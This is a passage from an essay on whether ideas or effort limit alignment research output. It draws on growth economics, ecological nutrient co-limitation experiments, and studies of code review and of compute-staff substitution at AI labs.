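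In Kremer's version of the model for work done in sequence, the best workers should go last if workers can spot a ruined item and stop, because a late mistake destroys more work. For example, one of Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas, another painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt did the face and hands. Research groups often do the opposite and have their most experienced people choose the idea. This may be reasonable because a bad idea can get through every later stage before anyone notices, while a badly prepared canvas is obvious at once.

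The answer also depends on how one counts stages. Kremer says a waiter's job can be described as one task done with a quality of 0.97, or as three tasks (taking the order, serving the food and collecting the payment) each done with a quality of about 0.99. Both descriptions are correct. In the ten-stage project, suppose "ideas" means the first stage and "effort" means the other nine. Perfect ideas would raise output by 11%, and perfect effort would raise it by 158%. Effort looks like the bottleneck only because the word covers nine stages. Many arguments about ideas and effort have this problem, since "effort" often includes everything from writing code to checking someone else's statistics.

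### Weak links

Charles Jones, an economist who studies long-run growth, has applied similar reasoning to automation across the whole economy. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model output as the result of many tasks, which they call "weak links", with a σ well below 1. In their simplest version, if every task but one had infinite output, total output would equal the output of the remaining task. If the other tasks have large but finite output, the total is lower, so the scarcest task's output is an upper limit on the total.

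Suppose a research agenda has ten equally important tasks, with the same number of people on each, and σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use as their baseline. Machines then take over some tasks and do an unlimited amount of each. The next table gives output relative to the starting point. The last column uses a formula from Tadepalli, who assumes that managers can move people freely between tasks.

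| Tasks taken over | Output if the people they replace leave | Output if those people move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 1.05 | 1.16 |
| 5 of 10 | 1.35 | 2.69 |
| 9 of 10 | 2.68 | 26.8 |

If nobody changes jobs, unlimited amounts of half the work raise output by only 35%. Moving people to the remaining tasks makes a big difference, particularly when few tasks remain. If machines do nine of the ten tasks and everyone moves to the tenth, output is ten times as high as it would be if the displaced people had left. In research, this gain depends on how well someone who used to write code can do the remaining task, and Kremer's example of the chefs suggests that they often can't do it well.

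The new paper's main evidence for weak links is computers' share of income. If σ is below 1, an input that becomes very abundant should earn a smaller share of total income, because its price falls faster than its quantity rises. With Cobb-Douglas, its share would stay constant. In American private business, computers' share was about 4.3% around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0%, despite an enormous increase in computing power. Jones and Tonetti say a σ below 1 predicts this decline.

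This is good evidence that cheaper computing has run into limits elsewhere, but it doesn't settle the value of σ. Computers' share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, when they were also getting cheaper very quickly. The model can accommodate that rise, because moving more tasks onto computers increases their share, but then we can't infer σ from the share alone. A figure for the whole economy also may not apply to alignment research.

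In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives an example closer to research. A desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. If that describes alignment research too, then one kind of effort has become abundant, and choosing what to do with it is a weak link.

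In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones and Tonetti, Bayesian Investor expects that weak links will still limit growth after 2030 but will mostly not involve human labour, and suggests energy as a more likely limit. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to how seriously economists take weak links. The theory alone can't resolve this, because a low σ implies that something scarce will limit output but doesn't identify what.

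### Changes that pay only together

In all of these functions, adding more of an input never reduces output. But real changes to a research programme can reduce it, because they often replace something that was working.

Suppose a team has an output of 10. It could switch to a new method for training sparse autoencoders, or it could hire two engineers. The method needs a lot of engineering, so without the engineers the team runs it badly and output falls to 8. Without the new method, the engineers have little to do but still need supervision, and output falls to 9. If the team does both, output rises to 15. (These figures are invented.)

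If a team needs a new method and more engineers at the same time, a manager who tries one change at a time will reject both. The results will also seem to support contradictory diagnoses: a shortage of effort, because the new method failed, and a shortage of ideas, because the engineers didn't help. Testing either input alone can't show that the team needs both.

Milgrom and Roberts (1994) explain how this can happen in *Complementarities and Systems*. They use "complements" in the broader of the two senses above, and a function is supermodular if all its inputs are complements in that sense. For two yes-or-no changes, this means the second change gains at least as much after the first as it would alone. In the example, hiring the engineers gains 7 after the switch to the new method and loses 1 without it, so the condition holds. The Cobb-Douglas function is also supermodular.

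Milgrom and Roberts use the example of Japanese industry, whose methods many foreign firms tried to copy after the country's post-war boom. Attempts to import single practices often failed partly or completely, but some firms that adopted many at about the same time did very well. Milgrom and Roberts argue that the practices supported each other, so one alone fit poorly in a Western firm.

That explanation is plausible, but their essay is an interpretation of history and doesn't test the explanation against alternatives. Perhaps the firms that copied everything were also better managed, or more desperate. Still, the logic applies to any organisation with strong complementarities. So does their warning that reform may make performance worse until the last piece is in place, and that the people in charge may give up before then. An alignment team that hires engineers but doesn't make the other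 changes needed may conclude that hiring them was a mistake.

### Whether anyone can count ideas

Every calculation above depends on measuring ideas in units, so that 4 units are twice as much as 2. We can measure effort well enough in researcher-months, but ideas have no comparable unit. Ten small variations on a known method are ten proposals, but few people would count them as ten times the quantity of ideas in one good reformulation of the problem.

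If one person counts ideas singly and another counts them in dozens, they will use different values of a and A in the formula but agree about σ. Other differences in counting matter a great deal. Suppose Tom gives extra credit to a large stock of ideas, counting 1, 4 or 9 units where Priya counts 1, 2 or 3. Priya finds that output follows a Cobb-Douglas function, I^0.5 × L^0.5, and concludes that ideas and effort are equally important, since 1% more of either raises output by 0.5%. By Tom's count, the same output data give I^0.25 × L^0.5, so he concludes that effort is twice as important as ideas.

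Even when an input has well-defined units, the estimate of σ can depend on how the input is measured. Whitfill and Wu's estimate fell from well above 1 to about zero when they measured compute by the number of large experiments it could support.

Tadepalli faces a similar difficulty with the level of AI technology, which "has no natural units", and solves it by working with ratios that are the same whatever the unit. Some claims about ideas and effort don't depend on the unit either. A team can keep its list of ideas fixed, add effort and see whether output still rises, then lengthen the list and try again, all without saying how many units of ideas are on the list. Where money can buy ideas, a funder can also compare the gains per dollar from workshops and salaries without counting the ideas.

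Supermodularity also requires less measurement than the constant-elasticity function. Milgrom and Roberts need only an order in which one choice counts as "more" than another, so their theory applies even to choices that can't be measured in units, such as business strategies. For research, it would be enough to agree that a team with the new method has more ideas than it had before.

Whether two inputs look like complements depends on the scale used to measure output. Suppose a team scores 1 at the start, 4 with a new idea, 4 with more staff and 10 with both. The idea adds 3 points without the extra staff and 6 points with them, so the two look like complements. But in proportional terms, the idea quadruples the score without the extra staff and multiplies it by only 2.5 with them, so the two look like the opposite. Which measure is right depends on what the score means, and for alignment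 research that is often unclear.

If the idea achieves nothing without the staff and something with them, the two are complements on any scale that ranks the results in the same order.

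## How effort produces ideas and ideas give effort something to do

The linear programme and the production function both start with a fixed supply of ideas. In research, someone has to find an idea before anyone can test it, and testing it often leads to the next one. A team that is short of ideas today may therefore have spent too little effort looking for them last year.

### Ideas that everyone can use at once

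Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, built a theory of economic growth on the fact that ideas are non-rival, meaning one person's use of an idea doesn't limit anyone else's. He contrasted a design with the ability to add. Someone who can add can't be in two places at once, and training a second person costs as much as training the first, but a design can be copied for almost nothing.

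In his example, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, then builds a factory and hires 100 workers to make it. A second factory with another 100 workers doubles the firm's output, measured in megabytes, without a second design. If the firm had also spent twice as long on the design and produced a 30-megabyte drive, output would have tripled. Doubling all the inputs more than doubles the output because the better design improves every drive in both factories.

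Some research ideas help every team that uses them. Suppose ten teams each have 30 researcher-months and a long list of ideas to test. If each test takes 6 researcher-months, the teams run 50 tests in total. If someone publishes a technique that cuts a test to 5 researcher-months, each team can run one more, so the field gains ten tests from a single idea. An untested proposal adds at most one new test, however many teams read it, because a second team that tests it is only replicating the first team's result.

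Romer's "ideas" are finished designs, whereas "idea" has so far meant a proposal that may not work. In his equation, the number of new ideas per year is δ × L × A, where L is the amount of research labour (which Romer measures by education and training), A is the existing stock of ideas, and δ is a constant for how productive research is. Doubling the number of researchers would permanently double the percentage rate at which the stock grows. Romer chose this form partly for convenience, and said that theory alone couldn't determine whether research opportunities were petering out.

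Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that data from industrialised countries contradict the prediction that more researchers mean faster growth. His modified version adds two exponents:

New ideas per year = δL^λA^φ

The exponent λ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers find only twice as many new ideas. The exponent φ describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. A positive φ means that researchers benefit from earlier discoveries, while a negative φ means that the easy discoveries have already been made, which economists call fishing out. Romer's equation sets both exponents to 1.

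The next table shows what happens when the stock of ideas doubles, with λ equal to 1.

| φ | New ideas per researcher | Researchers needed for the same percentage growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | doubles | same number |
| 0.5 | rises by 41% | 1.41 times as many |
| 0 | no change | 2 times as many |
| −1 | halves | 4 times as many |

The sign of φ also determines whether ideas and effort are complements in the broad sense. When φ is positive, a researcher discovers more in a field with many existing ideas than in one with few. When it is negative, each discovery makes the next researcher less productive, so existing ideas and new effort are the opposite of complements. Whatever the value of φ, ideas and effort can still be complements in testing, because an untested idea gives a tester something to do.

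If AI agents do research, ideas can also increase the supply of effort, since a better method for building AI systems yields better agents. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, add this loop to Jones's model. They calculate that progress in AI capabilities would keep accelerating, even with no growth in human labour or computing power, if each one-point gain on an index of capabilities raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that this effect has been 9% per point since coding agents appeared, and they think it has been rising. These figures are for capabilities research, but an alignment agenda would also gain better agents from the loop, even if none of its own ideas improved them.

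### Harder to find, in what sense

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measure research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the effective number of researchers working on it. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips. Sustaining it took more than 18 times as many researchers when they wrote as in the early 1970s, so research productivity had halved about four times. They found declines in every area they studied. The blog Nintil summarises the result as needing more and more research effort for the same yearly progress, and mentions that Boeing and Hünermund (2020) also applied the method outside the United States.

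The result depends on measuring progress in percentages. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the working paper, questions that benchmark. Going from 1,000 transistors to 2,000 and going from a billion to 2 billion are both doublings, but the second adds a million times as many transistors. If it takes 18 times as many researchers, each of them still adds far more transistors than a researcher in the 1970s did.

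Jones's equation is consistent with both descriptions. Chip density doubled roughly 20 times over the period, so each doubling took about 16% more researchers than the one before. If λ is 1 and A is measured by density, φ is about 0.8. Past discoveries helped chip researchers a great deal, though not quite enough to keep percentage growth constant with a fixed number of people. So "ideas are getting harder to find" doesn't have to mean that ideas are running out.

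In *Resetting the Innovation Clock*, Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026) accept that improvement gets harder within each line of technology but argue that growth can continue indefinitely. In their model, firms improve a product until they run out of ideas, and new firms arrive with products that have more room for improvement. For example, camera makers developed film cameras from simple boxes into single-lens reflex models until little was left to improve, and the digital camera then opened up work on sensors and image processing. When the researchers fit the model to American data, growth in income per head falls only from 2% to 1.78% a year if population growth drops from 1% to zero.

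That optimistic result depends on the model's assumption that a new product's initial quality rises with the average quality of existing products. If new products always started from the same level, growth in quality would eventually stall. Likewise, a new direction in alignment research helps much more if it can build on what people learned from the old one.

### The burden of knowledge

Research productivity can also fall because people have to learn more before they can contribute. Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, points out that nobody is born at the frontier of knowledge, and that reaching it takes more learning as knowledge accumulates. People can respond by studying for longer or by specialising, but specialists need colleagues with other expertise. For example, Ted Hoff had the original idea for the microprocessor and developed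 it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn the architecture into a working chip. Federico Faggin knew how, and may have been the only person in the world who did.

Benjamin Jones tested the theory on American patents. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the 1990s. Inventors working alone became less likely to switch fields between patents, and the average age at first invention rose by about 0.66 years per decade. The evidence on age is weaker because he found birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and they weren't a random sample. In fields with more accumulated knowledge, teams were larger and inventors more specialised, but inventors started at about the same age as in other fields. Jones's explanation is that people avoid careers that take longer to train for unless the pay is better, so they handle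 the extra knowledge by specialising.

In his model, this burden slows growth much as fishing out does. If output per researcher falls in an alignment agenda, the good ideas may be running out, or plenty may remain that only well-trained people can find. Better textbooks and mentoring would help a lot in the second case and little in the first, but the decline in output could look the same in either case. *Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2010) adds that later starts don't bring greater productivity after early middle age, so longer training leaves innovators with fewer productive years.

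### More combinations than anyone can test

In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) treated new ideas as combinations of old ones, like the new varieties plant breeders create by crossing existing ones. He concluded that growth is ultimately limited less by our ability to generate ideas than by our ability to process them into usable form.

This is because the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of methods. Three methods can form 3 pairs, five can form 10, and twenty can form 190. A team that can test ten pairs a year is short of ideas when it has three methods and short of effort when it has twenty. Every successful pair also becomes another method to combine. Once the team has more than five methods, adding more only lengthens the backlog. On this view, the bottleneck moves from ideas to effort once and doesn't move back.

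But a pair of methods is worth testing only if it might work. Charles Jones's *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022) repeats a story that the economist George Akerlof asked at one of Romer's early seminars whether most combinations were like chicken ice cream. Jones therefore gives each combination a random quality and assumes that only the best one found so far matters.

If the ideas in a field are all random draws of this kind, the chance that the next one beats everything so far is about 1 in K after K tests. Ten tests produce about 2.9 record results on average, counting the first, and a hundred produce about 5.2. The extra ninety tests therefore yield only two or three more improvements, even though the team never runs out of ideas. The size of those improvements depends on how common exceptional ideas are. If there are many, as in a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2, ten times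 as many tests make the best result about 3.2 times as good. If they are much rarer, as in an exponential distribution, each tenfold increase in tests only adds a fixed amount to the best result.

A team can do better than random draws if it can predict which combinations will work. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl add a combinatorial search to Charles Jones's 1995 model in *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (2018), and in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (2024) they model a researcher who uses AI predictions to decide which costly tests to run first. They treat generating and testing hypotheses as complements, and warn that better prediction may not bring gains without heavy investment in testing capacity.

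To see why, suppose that 5 out of 100 candidate ideas would work, and that a ranking puts all five somewhere in its top 20 but can't order them any further. (The figures are invented.)

| Tests the team can run | Average successes in random order | Average successes with the ranking | Gain from the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 20 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 60 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
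| 100 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Up to 20 tests, the ranking is worth more to a team with more testing capacity, so ranking and testing capacity are complements. Beyond 20, they are substitutes, because a team that can test almost everything has little need to choose what to test.

The same ranking can make a team want more testers or fewer. If a test costs $10,000 and a success is worth $100,000, a random candidate with a 5% chance of working isn't worth testing. A candidate from the top 20 has a 25% chance and is worth testing, so the ranking takes the team from running no tests to running up to 20. But a team that needs only one success, whatever the cost, runs about 17 tests on average without the ranking and 3.5 with it. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2022), in *Superhuman Science*, model innovation as a search in several stages and also conclude that better prediction can raise or lower the demand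 for testing, depending on the type of innovation.

### Dividing a team's time

A team that starts with no ideas must decide how much time to spend looking for them. Suppose it takes a researcher 2 months on average to find a testable idea and 6 months to test it. Each tested idea then takes 8 months, so a team with 40 researcher-months does best to spend 10 on search and 30 on tests, which is enough to find 5 ideas and test them all. If it split the time evenly, it would find 10 ideas but have time to test only 3.

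If the same people can do both jobs, labour is the only scarce input. One more month of work produces an eighth of a test. An idea from outside saves two months of search, so it adds a quarter of a test. Both increase output, so the team has no reason to say it is short of one rather than the other. If it notices a backlog of untested ideas, it can move people from search to testing.

But the team would gain far more from faster tests than from faster search. Halving the time it takes to find an idea raises output from 5 tests to 5.7, while halving the time a test takes raises it to 8. The team would run 6.7 tests if finding ideas took no time, and 20 if testing took none. Testing takes three-quarters of the team's time, which may be what some people mean when they call testing the bottleneck.

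The contrast between ideas and effort returns when only a few people can find good ideas. Suppose a team of ten has a year, or 120 researcher-months, and everyone can run tests but only some can search for good ideas.

| People who can find ideas | Tests in a year | What more testers would add |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | nothing |
| 2 | 12 | nothing |
| 3 or more | 15 | one test for every 8 months |

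If only one person can find ideas, the team gets 6 ideas a year and the others are idle for most of the year. The team behaves as if it had to combine ideas and effort in fixed proportions, and ideas are the bottleneck in the strict sense. If three people can find ideas, the shortage disappears, because search needs only a quarter of the team's time. So it matters how many people working on an agenda can do both jobs. A burden of knowledge lowers that number, and training can raise it.

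### The follow-up rate

The last calculation assumed that people find ideas by setting aside time to look for them. But many ideas come from tests. For example, an experiment may fail in an unexpected way that suggests a fix or a better question. The follow-up rate, b, is the average number of new testable ideas that each completed test yields.

Suppose an agenda starts with 10 ideas and b is 0.6. Those 10 tests suggest 6 more ideas, which suggest 3.6 more, and so on, for a total of 10/(1 − 0.6), or 25 tests. A team that runs 5 tests a quarter finishes in five quarters, and a team twice as large finishes in half the time. After two quarters the larger team has run 20 tests and the smaller team 10, which looks like strong evidence that effort was the bottleneck. But after five quarters both have run 25, so the extra people only made the work finish sooner.

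If b is 1.2 instead, a team that runs 5 tests a quarter gets 6 new ideas from them, so its backlog grows by 1 a quarter and never runs out. Doubling the team permanently doubles the rate of testing, and the backlog then grows by 2 a quarter. Ideas no longer limit the research, unless bad luck at the start makes it die out. If the number of follow-ups varies at random around 1.2 (following a Poisson distribution), a line of research that begins with a single idea has about a 69% chance of dying out, while one that begins with ten has about a 2% chance.

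Most agendas also get ideas from outside, such as methods from other fields. If b is 0.6 and 2 ideas a quarter come from outside, the agenda can sustain 2/(1 − 0.6), or 5 tests a quarter. Effort is the bottleneck for a team that can run only 4, because it gets 4.4 new ideas a quarter and builds up a backlog. A team that can run 8 uses up any backlog and then has to slow to 5, so its bottleneck is ideas.

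The sustainable rate rises steeply as b approaches 1. With the same 2 outside ideas, it is 10 tests a quarter when b is 0.8 and 20 when b is 0.9. Writing up failed experiments properly could therefore matter a lot, if it helps people see what to try next. So could sharing results between teams. Suppose each test in an agenda yields 1.2 follow-ups, but half of them need skills that the team doesn't have. For that team, b is only 0.6, and it will run out of ideas unless others pass theirs on. For the agenda as a whole, b can still be 1.2 if each follow-up reaches someone able to test it.

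### How the limit can alternate

In practice b is unlikely to stay constant. A new direction often raises many questions, and later tests raise fewer as people answer the obvious ones. The next table shows a team that can run 5 tests a quarter. Its direction gradually yields fewer new ideas, and in quarter 7 someone has an insight that leads to three more.

| Quarter | Ideas waiting at the start | Tests run | b | New ideas | Binding constraint |
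|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 1.6 | 8 | effort |
| 2 | 9 | 5 | 1.2 | 6 | effort |
| 3 | 10 | 5 | 0.8 | 4 | effort |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | 0.4 | 2 | effort |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 0.2 | 1 | effort |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | ideas |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | none | 3, from the insight | ideas |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 | ideas |
| 9 | 6 | 5 | 1.6 | 8 | effort |

Quarter 9 is the same as quarter 1, so the cycle can begin again. The shortage alternates between people and ideas, so "we need more people" and "we need more ideas" are both correct at different times.

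The backlog is a poor guide to what will happen next. The follow-up rate, or the number of new ideas per test, gives an earlier warning: it falls below 1 in quarter 3, when the backlog is longest. A leader who sees 9 ideas waiting at the start of quarter 4 and decides to hire may not have the new people ready until quarter 6, when only 2 ideas are left.

Over the whole cycle, both inputs limit output. The team runs 30 tests in eight quarters, an average of 3.75 a quarter. Six of those quarters are full-speed work, and the equivalent of two are lost to waiting. Suppose b depends on how many tests the team has run, not on the date, and the waiting time is the same for any size of team. Doubling the team would then give 30 tests in five quarters, or 6 a quarter. Halving the lost time instead would give about 4.3 a quarter.

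In general, a team that can run L tests a quarter, and loses w quarters to waiting for every 30 tests, averages 30/(30/L + w) tests a quarter. If we write I for 30/w, this becomes IL/(I + L), which is the earlier production function with σ = 0.5, apart from a factor of 2. At any moment, the team can't substitute effort for ideas at all. Over several cycles it can to some extent, because more effort shortens the busy periods, but not the waits. Someone who measures output by the quarter and someone who measures it by the decade could therefore disagree about σ without either being wrong.

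The waiting time needn't be fixed, though. A larger team may find the next insight sooner if idle testers can look for it, but extra testers can't speed it up if it has to come from one of a few people or from another field. Separate agendas also run out of ideas at different times, so a field with many agendas may grow quite smoothly, as the economy does in the model Aghion and colleagues use.

### When ideas differ in quality

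The follow-up rate counts all ideas equally, which is its most serious flaw. An experiment on sparse autoencoders can easily lead to three more settings to try, so a b above 1 may only mean that people are generating minor variations. If only a third of the follow-ups are worth testing, a b of 1.2 is effectively 0.4. An agenda that starts with 10 good ideas then supports about 17 worthwhile tests in total, and the rest of its backlog isn't worth testing.

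The model also assumes that every test takes equally long, that follow-ups are ready as soon as a test ends, and that ideas never go stale. Changing these assumptions alters the timing and can lower b, but better numbers are fairly easy to put into the same calculation. Quality is much harder to quantify, because a team often learns how good an idea was only years after testing it.

A simple assumption about quality can change the conclusion. Suppose again that the agenda starts with 10 ideas and b is 1.2, but each follow-up is worth half as much as the idea that led to it. The first 10 tests are worth 10 units, the next 12 are worth 6, and the 14.4 after that are worth 3.6. The number of tests grows without limit, but their total value never exceeds 25 units, the same ceiling as when b was 0.6 and every idea was equally good. A larger team approaches the ceiling sooner but never passes it,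 even though it always has more ideas waiting than it can test.

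## What measurements of complementary inputs have found

The agendas in the last few sections were made up, and the numbers chosen for them determined what limited them. Finding out what limits a real system requires measurement. Ecologists have made many such measurements, because they can add an input to a lake or a meadow and see what grows.

### Liebig's barrel and the two-by-two test

Liebig's law of the minimum, from the 1840s, holds that a plant's growth depends only on the nutrient in shortest supply relative to the plant's needs. The usual illustration is a barrel with staves of unequal length. Water escapes over the shortest stave, so lengthening any other stave adds no capacity, and lengthening the shortest helps only until another becomes the shortest. This is the fixed-proportions production function, with σ = 0. If it holds, there is always a bottleneck in the strict sense,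 except when two inputs tie for the shortest supply.

Liebig had individual crop plants in mind, but ecologists extended his law to whole ecosystems. Many came to believe that nitrogen limits growth on land and in the sea, and that phosphorus limits it in lakes.

The best test of whether a single nutrient limits growth uses four plots of land or tanks of lake water. The experimenter adds nitrogen to one, phosphorus to another, both to a third and nothing to the fourth. *Global analysis of nitrogen and phosphorus limitation of primary producers* (Elser, Bracken and colleagues, 2007) compiled 1,069 experiments and included only studies that had manipulated both nutrients. This matters because an ecologist who already thinks phosphorus limits lakes may add only phosphorus, and so never find that nitrogen also increases growth.

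On average, adding both nutrients raised growth much more than adding either one alone, on land, in fresh water and in the sea. Contrary to the usual belief, they had about equal effects on land and in fresh water, though nitrogen had the larger effect in the sea. Elser and colleagues think the most likely reason for the joint effect is that adding one nutrient soon makes the other scarce, which would happen if natural supplies of the two are nearly balanced.

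But averaging over many sites can hide single bottlenecks. Suppose half the lakes in a sample respond only to nitrogen and half only to phosphorus, and the right nutrient doubles growth. Adding either nutrient alone then raises growth by 50% on average, and adding both raises it by 100%. Someone who saw only these averages could conclude that both nutrients limit each lake, even though every lake has exactly one bottleneck. Someone who pooled data from many research agendas could make the same mistake.

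### What 641 experiments found

Harpole, Ngai and colleagues (2011), in *Nutrient co-limitation of primary producer communities*, avoided this problem by classifying experiments one at a time. From the same collection, they used the 641 experiments that had all four treatments. The growth figures in the next table are invented to illustrate each pattern, but the counts in the last column are real.

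| Pattern | Nothing added | Nitrogen | Phosphorus | Both | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single limitation | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 95 (15%) |
| Serial limitation | 10 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 141 (22%) |
| Independent co-limitation | 10 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 65 (10%) |
| Simultaneous co-limitation | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 114 (18%) |
| No response | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 131 (20%) |
| Negative response | 10 | 7 | 10 | 20 | 95 (15%) |

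Liebig's law fits the first two patterns, which make up 37% of the experiments. In serial limitation, nitrogen is the bottleneck at first and phosphorus becomes the bottleneck once there is enough nitrogen. Someone who added only phosphorus would see no effect and might wrongly conclude that the plants never need more of it.

Harpole and colleagues count only independent and simultaneous co-limitation as strict co-limitation, and these make up 28% of the experiments. Independent co-limitation clearly contradicts Liebig's law, because either nutrient helps on its own. Simultaneous co-limitation resembles the agenda with 10 ideas and exactly 60 researcher-months, where adding ideas or months helps only if both are added. It turned up in more experiments than single limitation did, which makes it hard to treat as an unusual tie under Liebig's law.

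Part of the reason may be how the experiments were scored. Growth had to exceed that of the untreated plot by 38.5% to count as a response, the threshold that best matched ordinary significance tests in the 124 studies with enough statistics to check. Suppose each nutrient alone raises growth by 30% and both together double it. This counts as simultaneous co-limitation at a threshold of 38.5%, but as independent co-limitation at 20%. The share of experiments with either kind fell from about 40% to 25% as Harpole and colleagues raised the threshold from 5% to more than 200%.

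The result also depends on how much of each input is added. Suppose a team has 10 ideas and 66 researcher-months, and each test uses one idea and 6 researcher-months. The team runs 10 tests and has 6 months left over, so ideas are the bottleneck in the strict sense. Ten more ideas would allow only one more test before the months ran out. Sixty more months would allow no more tests, but adding both would double the number of tests. By the ecologists' criterion, this team would show simultaneous co-limitation. A large addition tests whether the inputs are roughly balanced, while the strict claim is about the next small addition.

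Adding one nutrient reduced growth in a surprising 59 of the 95 cases, but adding both reversed the loss. This resembles the team that needed a new method and more engineers at the same time, and did worse with either alone. Some of these cases may be noise, because negative responses became more frequent as the threshold fell.

The answer can also depend on when someone measures. Experiments that found independent co-limitation tended to run longer. In one hayed grassland, the benefit of extra nitrogen disappeared over 17 years, possibly because potassium had become scarce. *Nitrogen Limitation of Pond Ecosystems on the Plains of Eastern Colorado* (Mischler, Taylor and Townsend, 2014) reports signs of a faster change in 21 ponds. Dissolved nitrogen fell over a single growing season while dissolved phosphorus stayed level, which suggests that the ponds went from co-limitation to nitrogen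 limitation.

That evidence is weaker than an experiment because it comes from the ratio of nutrients in the water. In the 115 experiments where Harpole and colleagues could check, the ratio of total nitrogen to total phosphorus at a site didn't predict which kind of limitation it had. They suggest the totals include forms plants can't use. Comparing the length of a team's list of ideas with the size of its staff has the same weakness, since many ideas may be unusable.

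A test of two inputs can also miss a shortage of a third. *Anaemic Streams* (Costello, Akinnifesi and colleagues, 2026) reports that iron and other trace metals often limit growth in streams. An experiment that added only nitrogen and phosphorus could record no response in a stream short of trace metals. Similarly, a test that varied only ideas and effort would miss a shortage of compute.

Results differ a lot between places. Harpole (2016) cites a global study in which about a quarter of sites showed no sign of nutrient limitation, and the rest differed in which resources limited them and how many. *Co-limitation of N and P is more prevalent in the Qinghai-Tibetan Plateau* reports that independent co-limitation was more common on the Tibetan grasslands than limitation by nitrogen alone, which the researchers had expected to be the most common. These differences are a reason to doubt claims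 about what limits alignment research in general, as opposed to claims about what limits a particular agenda.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect co-limitation in large systems. Harpole and colleagues cite work by Danger and others showing that a plant community can be co-limited even if every species obeys Liebig's law. Adding nitrogen favours some species and adding phosphorus favours others, so the mix of species changes and total growth responds to both nutrients. Similarly, every project on an agenda could have a single bottleneck while the agenda as a whole has two, as in the linear programme with two types of project.

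The two-by-two design is a good model for testing any bottleneck claim because it checks all the predictions of the strict claim, while adding only one input checks just some of them. If ideas are the bottleneck, more ideas alone should help, more effort alone should not, and extra effort should become useful only once there are enough ideas.

### Software after code became cheap

AI tools have made one of software companies' inputs, writing code, much more plentiful, though not as part of a planned two-by-two experiment. A programmer usually submits new code as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues review before merging it. If writing becomes faster and reviewing doesn't, changes should pile up waiting for review.

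*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a company whose managers told its developers to double their output using AI. By April 2026, pull requests per developer had risen to about 1.8 times their earlier level. Pull requests written with AI were about 56% longer than others and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. They also received about 9% more human comments, though they didn't need more rounds of revision. This suggests that reviewers were giving each one more attention.

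The share of the company's pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. If these shares apply to the 1.8-fold increase, the number of pull requests per developer that got a human review rose by a little under 40%, while the number that got none rose about fivefold. People therefore reviewed more code than before, but most of the added pull requests got no human review.

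This is fairly good evidence that the constraint moved from writing code to reviewing it. But the new constraint was partly a rule about who had to review code, which the company could relax much faster than it could train reviewers. Goldratt described both this kind of shift and constraints that come from rules.

It is harder to say whether the company lost anything by this. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, rose only 1.4-fold, so the number of reverts per pull request fell by about a fifth. That is reassuring, but people revert a change only after noticing a fault, and fewer people were now looking. The study also covers only one company and has no comparison group that got AI review without writing code faster. We therefore can't tell which of the ecologists' patterns it fits.

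*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a disagreement in the industry over human code review. One camp sees it as the bottleneck keeping companies from the gains they expected from AI, while another wants people to remain accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM instructs its AI agents that people must not review the code. The paper also cites a study in which AI adoption moved developers' effort from writing code to reviewing it without making them more productive overall.

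The two camps could agree on how long review takes and still disagree about whether it is a bottleneck, because the answer depends on the goal. Review delays merging code, but it is part of producing code that people can trust. Alignment researchers face a similar choice about checking results, but skipping the check is riskier in their field because a wrong result about a model's safety may look exactly like a right one.

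### Staff and compute in AI laboratories

AI companies offer a closer parallel to alignment research. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ for them from how each company's ratio of compute to staff responded to relative prices. Their equation is

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

where K is research compute, H is headcount, w is the average wage and r is the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu fitted this equation to 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They allowed each company its own constant, so that a company's lasting advantages wouldn't affect the estimate.

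When Whitfill and Wu measured compute as raw processing, they estimated σ at 2.58, which would make staff and compute strong substitutes. But researchers at a company that trains larger models may also need larger experiments, so they made a second estimate that replaced raw processing with the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest models. The estimate fell to −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that staff and compute are needed in fixed proportions.

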